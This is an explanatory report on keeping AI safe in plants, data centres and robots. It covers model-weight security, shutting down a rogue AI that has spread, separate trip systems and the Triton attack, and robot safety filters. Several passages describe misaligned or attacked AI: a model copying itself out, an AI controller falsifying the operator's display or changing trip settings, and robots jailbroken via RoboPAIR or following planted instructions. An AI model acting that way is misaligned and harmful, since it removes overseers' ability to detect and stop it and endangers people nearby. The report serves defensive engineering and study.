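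The leading developers are well short of the top security level. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarizes a *Financial Times* story in which security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes the same story as placing both below SL3. The difference matters because SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders.

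### A data centre designed for SL5

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building that would meet SL5 for *inference*, which means running a model after training. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. Data diodes make some links one-way, and mathematical proofs check the rules for passing data between parts. The software stays fixed and few people may enter.

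RAND says developers could build such a centre today with proven technology, which seems to contradict its 2024 conclusion. The conclusions probably differ mainly because the earlier report also covered training, research and public access over the internet. The new design leaves out most of the connections and software changes that those activities need.

Those omissions also limit the design's uses. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but says its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted entry make it unsuitable for general use. The next steps are detailed design and prototyping, so its security has not yet been tested in practice.

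*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a talk by Comer and Young (2026), describes how to secure an AI data centre against states. Their centre has no networking and very few staff on site, and its users must tolerate delays and interruptions. They found little benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. Having few staff means fewer people who could become insider threats, but also fewer who could serve as a second keyholder or switch the system off by hand.

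The design's main purpose is to keep attackers away from the model, but the same barriers would make it harder for the model to copy itself out.

### Who can switch a model off?

If the hypothetical water plant runs its model on a computer in the control room, an operator can unplug it. If the model runs in a provider's data centre, the plant can only cut its own link to it. Doing so stops new commands from reaching the pump, but the model keeps serving other customers.

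Neither step corrects a command that has already arrived. The pump's controller normally holds the last set point it received, so an operator who unplugs the model after a bad dose still has to reset or stop the pump.

The provider of a cloud model controls its main switch, and a government may be able to order the provider to shut the model off. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to shut off access to some of its models on national security grounds (Wallis, 2026, *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models*). A plant that relied on one of those models could have lost access at a time its operators didn't choose. Plants that use cloud models therefore need a way to run without them, and staff who have practised doing so.

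Shutting down one known data centre is fairly easy if its owner cooperates. Staff have to disconnect the batteries and backup generators as well as the grid supply, because data centres are designed to keep running through power cuts. But large providers run the same model in several data centres, so shutting one down may only move the work to another.

The problem is much harder once a copy has left the provider's control. A one-terabyte model could cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes, while a halt on the schedule that OpenAI described in August could take about an hour. One of RAND's SL4 measures uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At a limit of one megabyte a second, the same copy would take more than 11 days. RAND's experts also disagreed about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful, while others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate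 use.

Copies in many places also make complete success unlikely. Suppose a model is running at 20 sites, and authorities have a 95% chance of shutting down each one in time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

A single surviving copy could then spread again. But the largest models need a lot of specialized hardware to run, which limits where a copy could operate undetected.

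### Global options against a rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had spread around the world, and none looked reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding would cut the pulse's strength tenfold. The pulse could also cripple the power grid that people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

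The second option is to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organizations that run its central address directory are headquartered in the United States, which might make the directory the easiest target. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, and a capable AI might not need the directory. Cutting the physical connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to finish removing it without the internet.

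The third option is to release other software against the AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work, but nobody has shown that it would. Software with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, but notes that they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse when authorities can identify specific targets. Vermeer also doesn't rule out a coordinated international shutdown, and argues that planning one before a crisis could make more options available.

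Authorities may have difficulty identifying what to shut down. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to work out who was responsible. To cut the power, authorities would also have to know which buildings the agents were running in.

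## What protects power, water and chemical plants that use AI?

The main protection for a power, water or chemical plant that uses AI is separate equipment that stops the process when a reading crosses a limit, whatever the AI has commanded. Plants need this equipment because people may not switch off the AI in time. It works only if neither the AI nor an attacker can change it, so which systems an AI controller can access matters more than how well it controls the process.

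### From advice to direct control

Much of the AI in these plants is only advisory. CISA gives a fictional example in which a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and the maintenance team decides what to repair. A wrong forecast might lead the team to replace a good part or miss a failing one, but the model can't control the generator.

A few plants now let AI set valves directly. One is an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan that purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not fully solved this problem.

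Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company handed control to an AI model in stages. (Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, sponsored the article.) The model first learned on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the model controlled the valves itself.

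In early 2022 the AI system ran the column for 35 days without an operator taking over. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system used 40% less steam than manual control. According to ENEOS, it has run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

Four years is too short to show that dangerous failures are rare. If a controller fails at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ times a year, the chance of seeing no failures in four years is

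$$e^{-4\lambda}$$

That chance is still 5% when $\lambda$ is 0.75, or three failures every four years. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year, ENEOS would need about 30 years without a failure.

At ENEOS, fixed rules limit what the model can do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can turn the model off. The company didn't rely on the model's track record. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there, said the model "was never the only safety barrier".

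The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses AI on a more hazardous process. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents there directly control the removal of acid gas, which typically contains poisonous hydrogen sulphide. The company trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to a control system that kept the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas. Operators also intervened much less often, which saves work but gives them less practice.

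Google made the same move from advice to control several years earlier. From 2016, an AI system recommended settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and operators applied them. By 2018 the system applied the settings itself, as *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different actions and chose those that would use the least energy within its safety limits.

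Google put several checks around the system. It discarded low-confidence actions, and a local controller checked each instruction from the cloud against its own limits. Operators could return to conventional automation at any time. Google also restricted the AI to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety. This was sensible because an optimizer often finds the largest savings close to a limit, where there is little room for error. The savings still averaged about 30%.

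A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022), reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two commercial sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

The survey also doubts that Google's data-centre controller used reinforcement learning, although *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes it that way. The doubt seems reasonable, because Gamble and Gao describe a system that predicts outcomes and picks the best one, a long-established engineering method called predictive control. The local controller's check would work the same way in either case.

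### How a safety instrumented system works

A safety instrumented system (SIS) acts only when a reading leaves the normal range, whereas an ordinary controller adjusts the process constantly.

On a chemical reactor that could burst, the SIS closes valves to stop the flow into the reactor if the pressure rises above a fixed *trip point*. Many plants use three sensors and close the valves when any two read above the trip point, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

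The trip point has to leave time for the valves to close. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 10 bar and could burst at 20. If the pressure can climb by 0.5 bar a second and the valves take 6 seconds to close, the pressure may rise another 3 bar after the system reacts. The trip point must then be below 17 bar, and lower still to allow for sensor error.

Engineers often choose valves that need power or compressed air to stay open, so a spring closes them if the supply fails. Closing a valve is not enough to make some processes safe. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator (HSE), gives the example of emergency cooling, which works only while the plant has power and water. HSE also advises that a system that has tripped should normally stay tripped until someone resets it. Otherwise, if high pressure caused the trip, a faulty controller could push the process back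 into danger as soon as the pressure fell.

An SIS may wait years before anyone needs it, and a valve that has jammed open looks the same as one that works. Engineers therefore rate each safety function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed. The rating is its safety integrity level (SIL). The instrument maker PR electronics lists these ranges from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants:

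| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |

These ratings depend heavily on testing. For a single device that fails unnoticed at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, and that staff test every $T$ years, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

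$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A valve that jams once in 50 years on average has a 0.01 probability of being jammed when it is needed if staff test it every year. If they test it only every five years, the probability rises to 0.05.

### Why plants keep it separate

If the controller and the safety system share a valve and it jams open, the process goes out of control and the safety system can't stop it. IEC (2003), an early edition of the guidance to the IEC 61511 standard, gives this as one reason to separate the two systems.

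Separation also restricts who can change the safety system. Engineers adjust ordinary controllers often, and on a combined system any of them might be able to alter the trip points. With a separate system, they can change the controller without reassessing all the safety functions. This is particularly useful with AI, because engineers may want to retrain the model several times a year.

Adding a second safety system helps less than the numbers suggest if it is a copy of the first. In an example from IEC, a system fails on about 3 of every 10,000 demands. Two fully independent systems of that quality would fail together about once in 10 million demands. IEC calls this calculation incorrect for similar systems because one programming mistake, maintenance error or lightning strike can disable both. If just 5% of failures affected both systems, they would fail together about once in 65,000 demands:

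$$0.05 \times 0.000305 \approx 0.000015$$

IEC suggests building the second system from parts as different as possible, such as simple relays instead of software.

### Multiplying the layers

Engineers estimate the combined effect of several safeguards with a method called *layer of protection analysis*. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each layer fails to stop it:

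$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{initiating}} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_n$$

Suppose the reactor's controller causes a dangerous rise in pressure 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An operator who sees the alarm fails to stop it 1 time in 10, the SIS fails 1 time in 100, and a relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The relief valve is a mechanical device that the pressure itself pushes open. The accident frequency is then

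$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

These numbers are illustrative, but two of them are close to real guidance. HSE takes 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to act correctly, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional design and training might achieve. It also won't accept a claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. The same limit would apply to an AI controller, however good its record, unless it was designed and managed as a safety system.

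Now suppose the plant installs an AI controller that causes ten times as many dangerous faults. The table shows how the result depends on what else the AI can change.

| Controller | Dangerous faults a year | Layers that still count | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 0.1 | Operator, SIS, relief valve | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| AI ten times worse | 1 | Operator, SIS, relief valve | 1 in 100,000 |
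| The same AI, able to falsify the operator's display | 1 | SIS, relief valve | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same AI, also able to change the trip settings | 1 | Relief valve | 1 in 100 |
| AI ten times better than the ordinary controller, with the same access | 0.01 | Relief valve | 1 in 10,000 |

Making the controller ten times worse makes accidents ten times as frequent. Giving it access to the display and the trip settings multiplies their frequency by another 1,000. An AI that is ten times better than the ordinary controller, but has that access, therefore causes accidents 100 times as often as the ordinary controller without it. The last two rows assume that the AI's faults always disable the layers it can reach. That is pessimistic for random errors, but realistic for an attacker who has taken over the AI or for a model that is hiding what it does.

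*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, UK guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, cites a limit under which an event that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the reactor could cause such an accident, the risk would be 50 times the limit with the AI that has full access, and one-twentieth of the limit with the equally unreliable AI that has no access. The limit covers a whole site, so each reactor would need to be safer at a plant with many of them.

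The Buncefield guidance also sets strict rules for what counts as a layer. A layer must be able to prevent the accident by itself, be independent of the original fault and of the other layers, and be testable. If a tank overflows because its gauge has stuck, an alarm that uses the same gauge doesn't count. By the same reasoning, an operator shouldn't count as a layer if the AI supplies the only readings the operator sees. A separate pressure gauge, wired directly to the control room, would restore that layer cheaply.

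The quality of the controller still matters. The SIL ranges in the earlier table apply to safety functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year. If an AI caused dangerous faults every month, the plant would regularly need the SIS to act, and the SIS's failure rate would largely determine how often accidents happened.

An AI may also cause faults that the plant's hazard study doesn't list. Google's cooling system found strategies that surprised its operators, such as using winter weather to make colder water than usual. That was harmless in a data centre, but an unfamiliar strategy in a chemical plant could create a hazard that no trip point covers. A review of earlier analyses for fuel depots found that engineers had missed some causes of accidents even with conventional controls. Operators should therefore repeat the hazard study before an AI takes control and whenever they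 widen its limits.

The reactor's relief valve is hard to sabotage remotely because it has no software, but it must be large enough for the worst rise in pressure, and it may release something toxic. The IEC accepts a safety instrumented system (SIS) in place of a relief valve where the valve would be too small or the plant must avoid a release. Those plants have no mechanical backup, so they depend more on preventing unauthorized access to the SIS.

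### Triton and the key switch

In 2017, attackers targeted the safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as Triton or Trisis, was designed for Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that the malware let the attackers replace the controllers' logic. They could have made the system ignore a dangerous pressure, then caused that pressure through the ordinary controls.

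The plant had made two mistakes that exposed the controllers. According to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, the plant had connected the SIS to its operations network, against standard practice, and a controller's key switch was in the "program" position. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that these controllers accept a new program only in that position, so turning the key to "run" would have blocked the attackers' program.

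The attack did no known physical damage. Some of the safety controllers detected a problem and shut the process down, which eventually led investigators to the malware. A fault in the attack partly saved the plant, so the outcome is poor evidence that the remaining layers of protection would have prevented damage.

Dragos thought the malware posed little immediate threat to other plants because the attackers had built it for one target. Trend Micro adds that they must have studied that model of controller very closely. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* warns that attackers could still repeat the method on any make of safety system.

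A key switch costs almost nothing and greatly reduces the time available to a remote attacker. If engineers turn it to "program" for 20 hours a year, an attacker has those 20 hours instead of 8,760. But malware on the engineers' computer could wait for the key to turn and then send its program along with theirs. Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware is Bold and Important* therefore recommends also separating the safety network and not connecting the engineering computers that serve it to any other control or office network. An alarm that sounds whenever the key leaves "run" would also catch the simplest mistake, forgetting to turn it back.

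An AI agent that helps engineers write control software could have legitimate access to the computer that the Triton attackers had to break into. The key would still stop the agent from changing the safety system, as long as a person holds the key and checks the new program before turning it.

### What the joint guidance recommends

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance that applies the same principle of independence to AI. Four of its recommendations deal directly with AI's influence over a process.

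CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It reasons that AI may hallucinate and may not be reliable enough for critical decisions. The same concern applies to a language model that only summarizes alarms, if operators read the summary instead of the alarms.

CISA also prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no persistent access to the plant. A data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction, can enforce this for a model that only gives advice. It would block a controller like Google's, which sent commands from the cloud to the equipment. An operator that wants direct AI control without an inbound link has to run the model on site. Since 2023, Yokogawa has offered its AI for controllers installed at the plant.

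CISA advises limiting AI control without a human in the loop because it is concerned that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The advice does not ban such control. A plant could let the AI act within set thresholds and require a person to step in when a reading crosses a threshold or conflicts with a separate sensor. ENEOS works in a broadly similar way, since its operators no longer approve each valve movement but still respond to alarms.

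The fourth recommendation is to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails or performs badly. The owner should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before the plant switches. Switching back is straightforward for Google, which kept its earlier automation as a backup. It is harder at ENEOS, where conventional automation had never fully handled the column. Operators there would presumably have to go back to adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, which some of them may not have done for four years. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode such skills, so operators need regular practice without it.

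CISA also recommends that plants log the AI's actions under a separate identity, so investigators can distinguish them from an operator's. It advises plants to ask suppliers whether a device can run without a constant cloud connection and whether the owner can turn off its AI features.

### Objections from practitioners

Some security specialists think plants aren't ready to follow this advice. Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* reports that experts think plants must fix existing weaknesses before they add AI. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, the security company e2e-assure warns that attackers already use AI while plants' defences lag behind official advice.

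Dragos found that fewer than 10% of operational technology networks have network monitoring (summarized in Sivesind, 2026, *OT/ICS Report*). In 30% of the incidents that Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began with a hunch that something was wrong. Without monitoring, a plant's operators couldn't reliably tell whether a harmful command came from its AI or an attacker, or whether a sensor had failed.

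Sending data out of the plant also creates a risk. Sivesind reports that attackers now steal configuration files and alarm data to learn how to manipulate physical processes. An AI project may gather the same information on an office network, where it is easier to steal. To reduce this risk, CISA suggests sending out only the summaries or measurements the model needs. Keeping network diagrams and safety logic out of the training data would protect the information most useful to attackers.

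Plant engineers object instead that a human in the loop can defeat the purpose of the AI. Yokogawa argues that ending manual inputs at ENEOS reduced operators' stress and helped prevent human error. If operators had to approve every adjustment, they would have much of their old workload back. By HSE's typical figure, a person would still miss about one dangerous fault in ten. An SIL 2 trip system misses no more than one in 100, so a plant that can afford only one of the two should usually choose the trip system for any hazard that a sensor can detect in time.

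Both groups agree that many plants don't need AI control. NSA (2025), one of the agencies behind the guidance, advises adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. ENEOS chose its column because conventional control had been inadequate there, and it didn't change the controllers that already worked well.

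## What keeps people safe around AI-driven robots and factory machines?

Fences, sensors that stop the machine, and limits on speed and force provide most of the protection for people who work around robots. Like the trip system on a chemical reactor, they don't depend on the controller, so they protect people from being hit or crushed just as well when an AI model runs the robot. They do little to stop a robot from slowly pouring boiling water on someone's hand. That kind of harm is a bigger concern with AI-driven robots because nobody has checked their actions in advance.

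### Fences and light curtains

A traditional factory robot repeats a fixed program inside a fence. An interlock stops the robot's arm when someone opens the gate. Where workers often have to load parts, a light curtain can replace part of the fence. It is a row of light beams, and the robot stops when anything breaks a beam.

The curtain has to be far enough away that the arm stops before a person can reach it. Engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the arm takes half a second to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres away. A heavier load can make the arm take longer to stop, so the reliability of the distance depends on how reliable the measured stopping time is.

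None of this depends on which program the robot runs. But a fence takes up space and keeps the robot away from work that people do. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, argues that no warehouse could put walls around each of 150 robots, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

### Sharing the space

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) revised for the first time since 2011. The new edition includes requirements, previously in a separate document, for robots that share a space with people. It covers methods such as speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

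With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone gets too close. A simplified version of the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $t_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop, and $b$ is how far it travels while braking. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes to a stop in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. It must stay at least 1.1 metres from someone walking towards it. At a quarter of the speed, with the same braking strength, it needs only about 0.36 metres. Real calculations add a margin for sensor error.

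Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. If a moving arm with effective mass $m$ and speed $v$ presses into a body part with stiffness $k$, the peak force is roughly

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

With an illustrative mass of 3 kilograms, speed of 0.5 metres a second and stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre, the force is 150 newtons, about the weight of a 15-kilogram object. Doubling the speed doubles the force.

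A rounded gripper might press that hard on a shoulder without injuring it, but a knife in the same gripper would concentrate the force on a tiny area. The standard therefore avoids the popular term "collaborative robot" and calls only a whole application collaborative, including the tool and the task. This definition is hard to apply to a robot that runs on a general-purpose model, because its owner may give it a new tool and a new task every hour.

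ISO 10218 also covers only workplaces that exclude the public. According to ISO (2025), its second part, on robots installed for a particular job, leaves out household products, healthcare, and service robots that the public can approach. It also leaves out the hazards of movement when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Another standard, ISO 13482, applies to some robots outside industry, but ISO 10218 doesn't cover many of the places where companies hope to sell AI-driven robots.

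### Robots that fall over when the power is cut

For an arm bolted to the floor, the safe state is usually stopped with the brakes on. A walking robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors, so cutting the power can make it fall. If a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres as it collapses, the fall releases

$$70 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 550 \text{ joules}$$

That is as much energy as a 10-kilogram toolbox gains in a fall of 5.6 metres.

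Most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable without power, according to a study group at the engineers' association IEEE (2025). The British standards body BSI says the existing standards don't fully cover self-balancing industrial robots. The one for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites.

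A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close this gap. ISO describes it as covering robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", and lists it as a committee draft, an early stage. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may not be finished before mid-2028. It too will apply only to industrial sites that bar or restrict public access.

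A different international standard for legged robots, released in 2026, measures performance. According to 李 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, it tests how well a robot handles stairs, slopes and obstacles, perceives its surroundings and makes decisions. A robot could do well on these tests and still be dangerous to stand beside.

Agility announced Digit 5 in September 2026 rather than wait for the safety standard. It designed the robot to work near people without the barriers that earlier models needed. When Digit 5 detects someone, it moves away, stops or sits down. Sitting is a sensible safe state because a seated robot can't fall far. But sitting down requires power, working motors and balance control, so a robot that has lost any of these may be unable to sit.

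Agility's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation by then. Even if nobody had been seriously hurt in that time, the record would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of serious injuries was below about one per 22,000 hours, or one for every 11 years of full-time work. Most of the hours also presumably came from earlier models behind barriers, so they are weak evidence about the risk of working beside a Digit 5.

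*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that workplace robots have been involved in injuries, fires and, in extreme cases, deaths. It gives no rates, and there is hardly any better injury data for AI-driven robots.

### Why foundation models strain this method

A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data, such as GPT or Claude. When a robot runs a fixed program, an engineer can check every movement in advance and work out where the robot could hit someone. A robot that uses a foundation model may turn the instruction "clean up the spill" into a new sequence of actions on the spot, so nobody can review it beforehand.

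A robot's movement alone may not show whether an action is safe. In *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, gives the example of pouring from a kettle. The tilt and the flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Barez contrasts this with chatbots, which can refuse to give a bomb recipe in any context.

*LEASH* reports similar failures in tests. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. A filter that only prevents collisions could have allowed both actions.

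A strong enough fence contains a machine whatever its software does, so Barez is wrong, taken literally, to write that you can't build a cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges in real time. But a robot in a kitchen or a hospital ward can't be fenced off from the people it helps, because it has to work among them.

### Do the models refuse dangerous instructions?

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a model's own refusals would protect people. For each of three systems, they chose seven harmful actions, such as colliding with a person, and requested each one five times. They then repeated the requests using RoboPAIR, an automated method that circumvents a model's safeguards.

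| System | Harmful requests carried out when asked directly | Carried out once safeguards were circumvented |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Dolphins, a driving model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot using GPT-4o | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog using GPT-3.5 | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

Dolphins only wrote driving plans, whereas the Go2 physically carried out its commands. The models are also long out of date, so these figures are poor evidence about current models.

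The Go2's language model could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into whatever was in its path. This result has more to do with the robot's design than with the model's age. A better model would be less likely to turn off obstacle avoidance, but a manufacturer could prevent it entirely by not giving the model access to the setting.

Later results are mixed. Some scenes in the *LEASH* tests contained a planted instruction, such as a note asking the robot to put a power bank in water. Apart from the two weakest models, only one model followed such an instruction, and only once. But Sun and colleagues found that models refused far fewer unsafe tasks when they controlled a robot than when they answered in chat. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), simulated robots without extra protection carried out 48% of malicious instructions.

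The models in *LEASH* did poorly when the instruction was harmless and the danger lay in how they carried it out. In one task, a user asks the robot to put a cup on a coaster, and a laptop is in the way. The model has to detect the laptop and steer the robot around it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help here, because the request is harmless.

### Barez's case for layers outside the model

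Barez concludes that designers should separate safety from the model's decisions, so that a robot doesn't rely on a chatbot to decide whether it is safe to swing a heavy arm near someone's face. Barez wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that the arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails.

No factory test can show what a model will do with an unfamiliar object in a messy room. Attackers can also get around a model's refusals, and some physical mistakes are irreversible. The robot therefore needs a safeguard that can stop it and doesn't share the model's errors. Chemical plants keep their automatic shutdown systems separate from their controllers for much the same reason.

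Zones around people are harder to build than trip systems, because people move and the system has to detect them. A laser scanner can measure distances without AI, but it may not distinguish a person from a trolley, so the robot would stop for both. A camera with an AI model can tell them apart, but then the safety layer depends on another AI being right. Digit 5, for example, uses AI and sensors to detect people. A separate detector is still an improvement, because it has one narrow job and engineers can measure how often it misses someone.

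Barez's two examples also don't fully solve the kettle problem. The arm could stay outside the zone while the water enters it, and people may not realize they need the brake until the water is falling. A larger zone would help with the kettle but rule out jobs such as helping a patient out of bed.

Barez also co-wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which argues for layered guardrails that take context into account. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists the paper's three proposals as clearer written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages, and training data about safety. Two of these improve the model itself, which makes the approach more convincing than external layers alone. To avoid scalding someone, a robot pouring from a kettle needs some understanding of what is in the kettle and whether a person's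 hand is under it.

### How a run-time filter works

A run-time filter checks what the model proposes before the robot does it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends filtering at two points. A decision gate checks the plan and sends a bad one back for replanning. An action filter checks the motor commands and changes any that would break a physical limit.

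A common kind of action filter uses a *control barrier function*, which measures how far the robot is from danger. For a robot that must stay at least $d_{\min}$ from a person, a simple version limits its approach speed to

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - d_{\min})$$

where $d$ is the current distance and $\alpha$ sets how early the robot slows down. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the model proposed:

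$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \,\in\, \text{permitted}} \lVert u - u_{\text{model}} \rVert^2$$

Suppose $d_{\min}$ is 0.5 metres and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. At 1.5 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres a second. At 0.75 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres a second, so the filter reduces a command of 1 metre a second to 0.5 and leaves a command of 0.3 unchanged. At 0.5 metres, the robot must stop approaching.

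*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a related filter for a navigation robot. The filter converts safety instructions in ordinary language into limits on position and speed, then overrides the planned motion when necessary, while staying as close as possible to the original path.

These filters fail if the measurements are wrong. If the camera in the example places a person 0.4 metres too far away, the filter permits 0.8 metres a second at the point where the robot should have stopped. The model may make the same mistake if it uses the same camera. Li and colleagues explain that an error in perception can carry through to reasoning, planning and action. Giving the filter its own sensor would make it less likely that the filter and the model fail together.

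Kim and colleagues point out that action filters also need a list of unsafe conditions and an accurate model of how the robot moves. A robot carrying a heavy load may brake more slowly than the filter's model predicts. A filter that measures only distance to people won't stop a robot from putting a phone in water.

### How well do decision gates work?

LEASH, the decision filter that the paper is named after, is meant to catch hazards such as a phone in water. A fast AI model uses the current camera images to score each proposal for safety, and the system blocks any that score too low. LEASH checks the user's instruction, then each action, and finally any gripper opening or pouring during a longer movement. The model that plans the robot's actions also receives the written safety rules.

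| Model controlling the robot | Setting | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.2% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Physical robot | 23.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Physical robot | 76.9% | 38.5% |

The reductions are large, and in simulation the checks added less than 2% to the time that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took. But the same team designed the filter and the test. Each result on the physical robot comes from only 13 runs, and even zero harmful runs out of 13 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 21%. The filter also doesn't meet Barez's standard, because it works only if another AI judges the images correctly.

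Clumsy movement caused some of the remaining harm. Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and a camera on the robot's wrist, and GPT-6 Luna collided with people in simulation. A gate that judges whether an action makes sense may approve one that the robot then carries out badly. Force limits would reduce the harm from such collisions.

A low harm rate can also mean that the robot did very little. On the physical robot, four of the leading models never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife, with or without LEASH. A commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but safely completed only 28% of them.

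*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* shows the same trade-off among other filters. RoboSafe was the best at stopping attacks but also blocked 91% of safe instructions. *RoboSafe* (2025), its designers' own paper, describes it much more favourably, reporting that only about 5% of attacks still succeeded and calling the method highly efficient.

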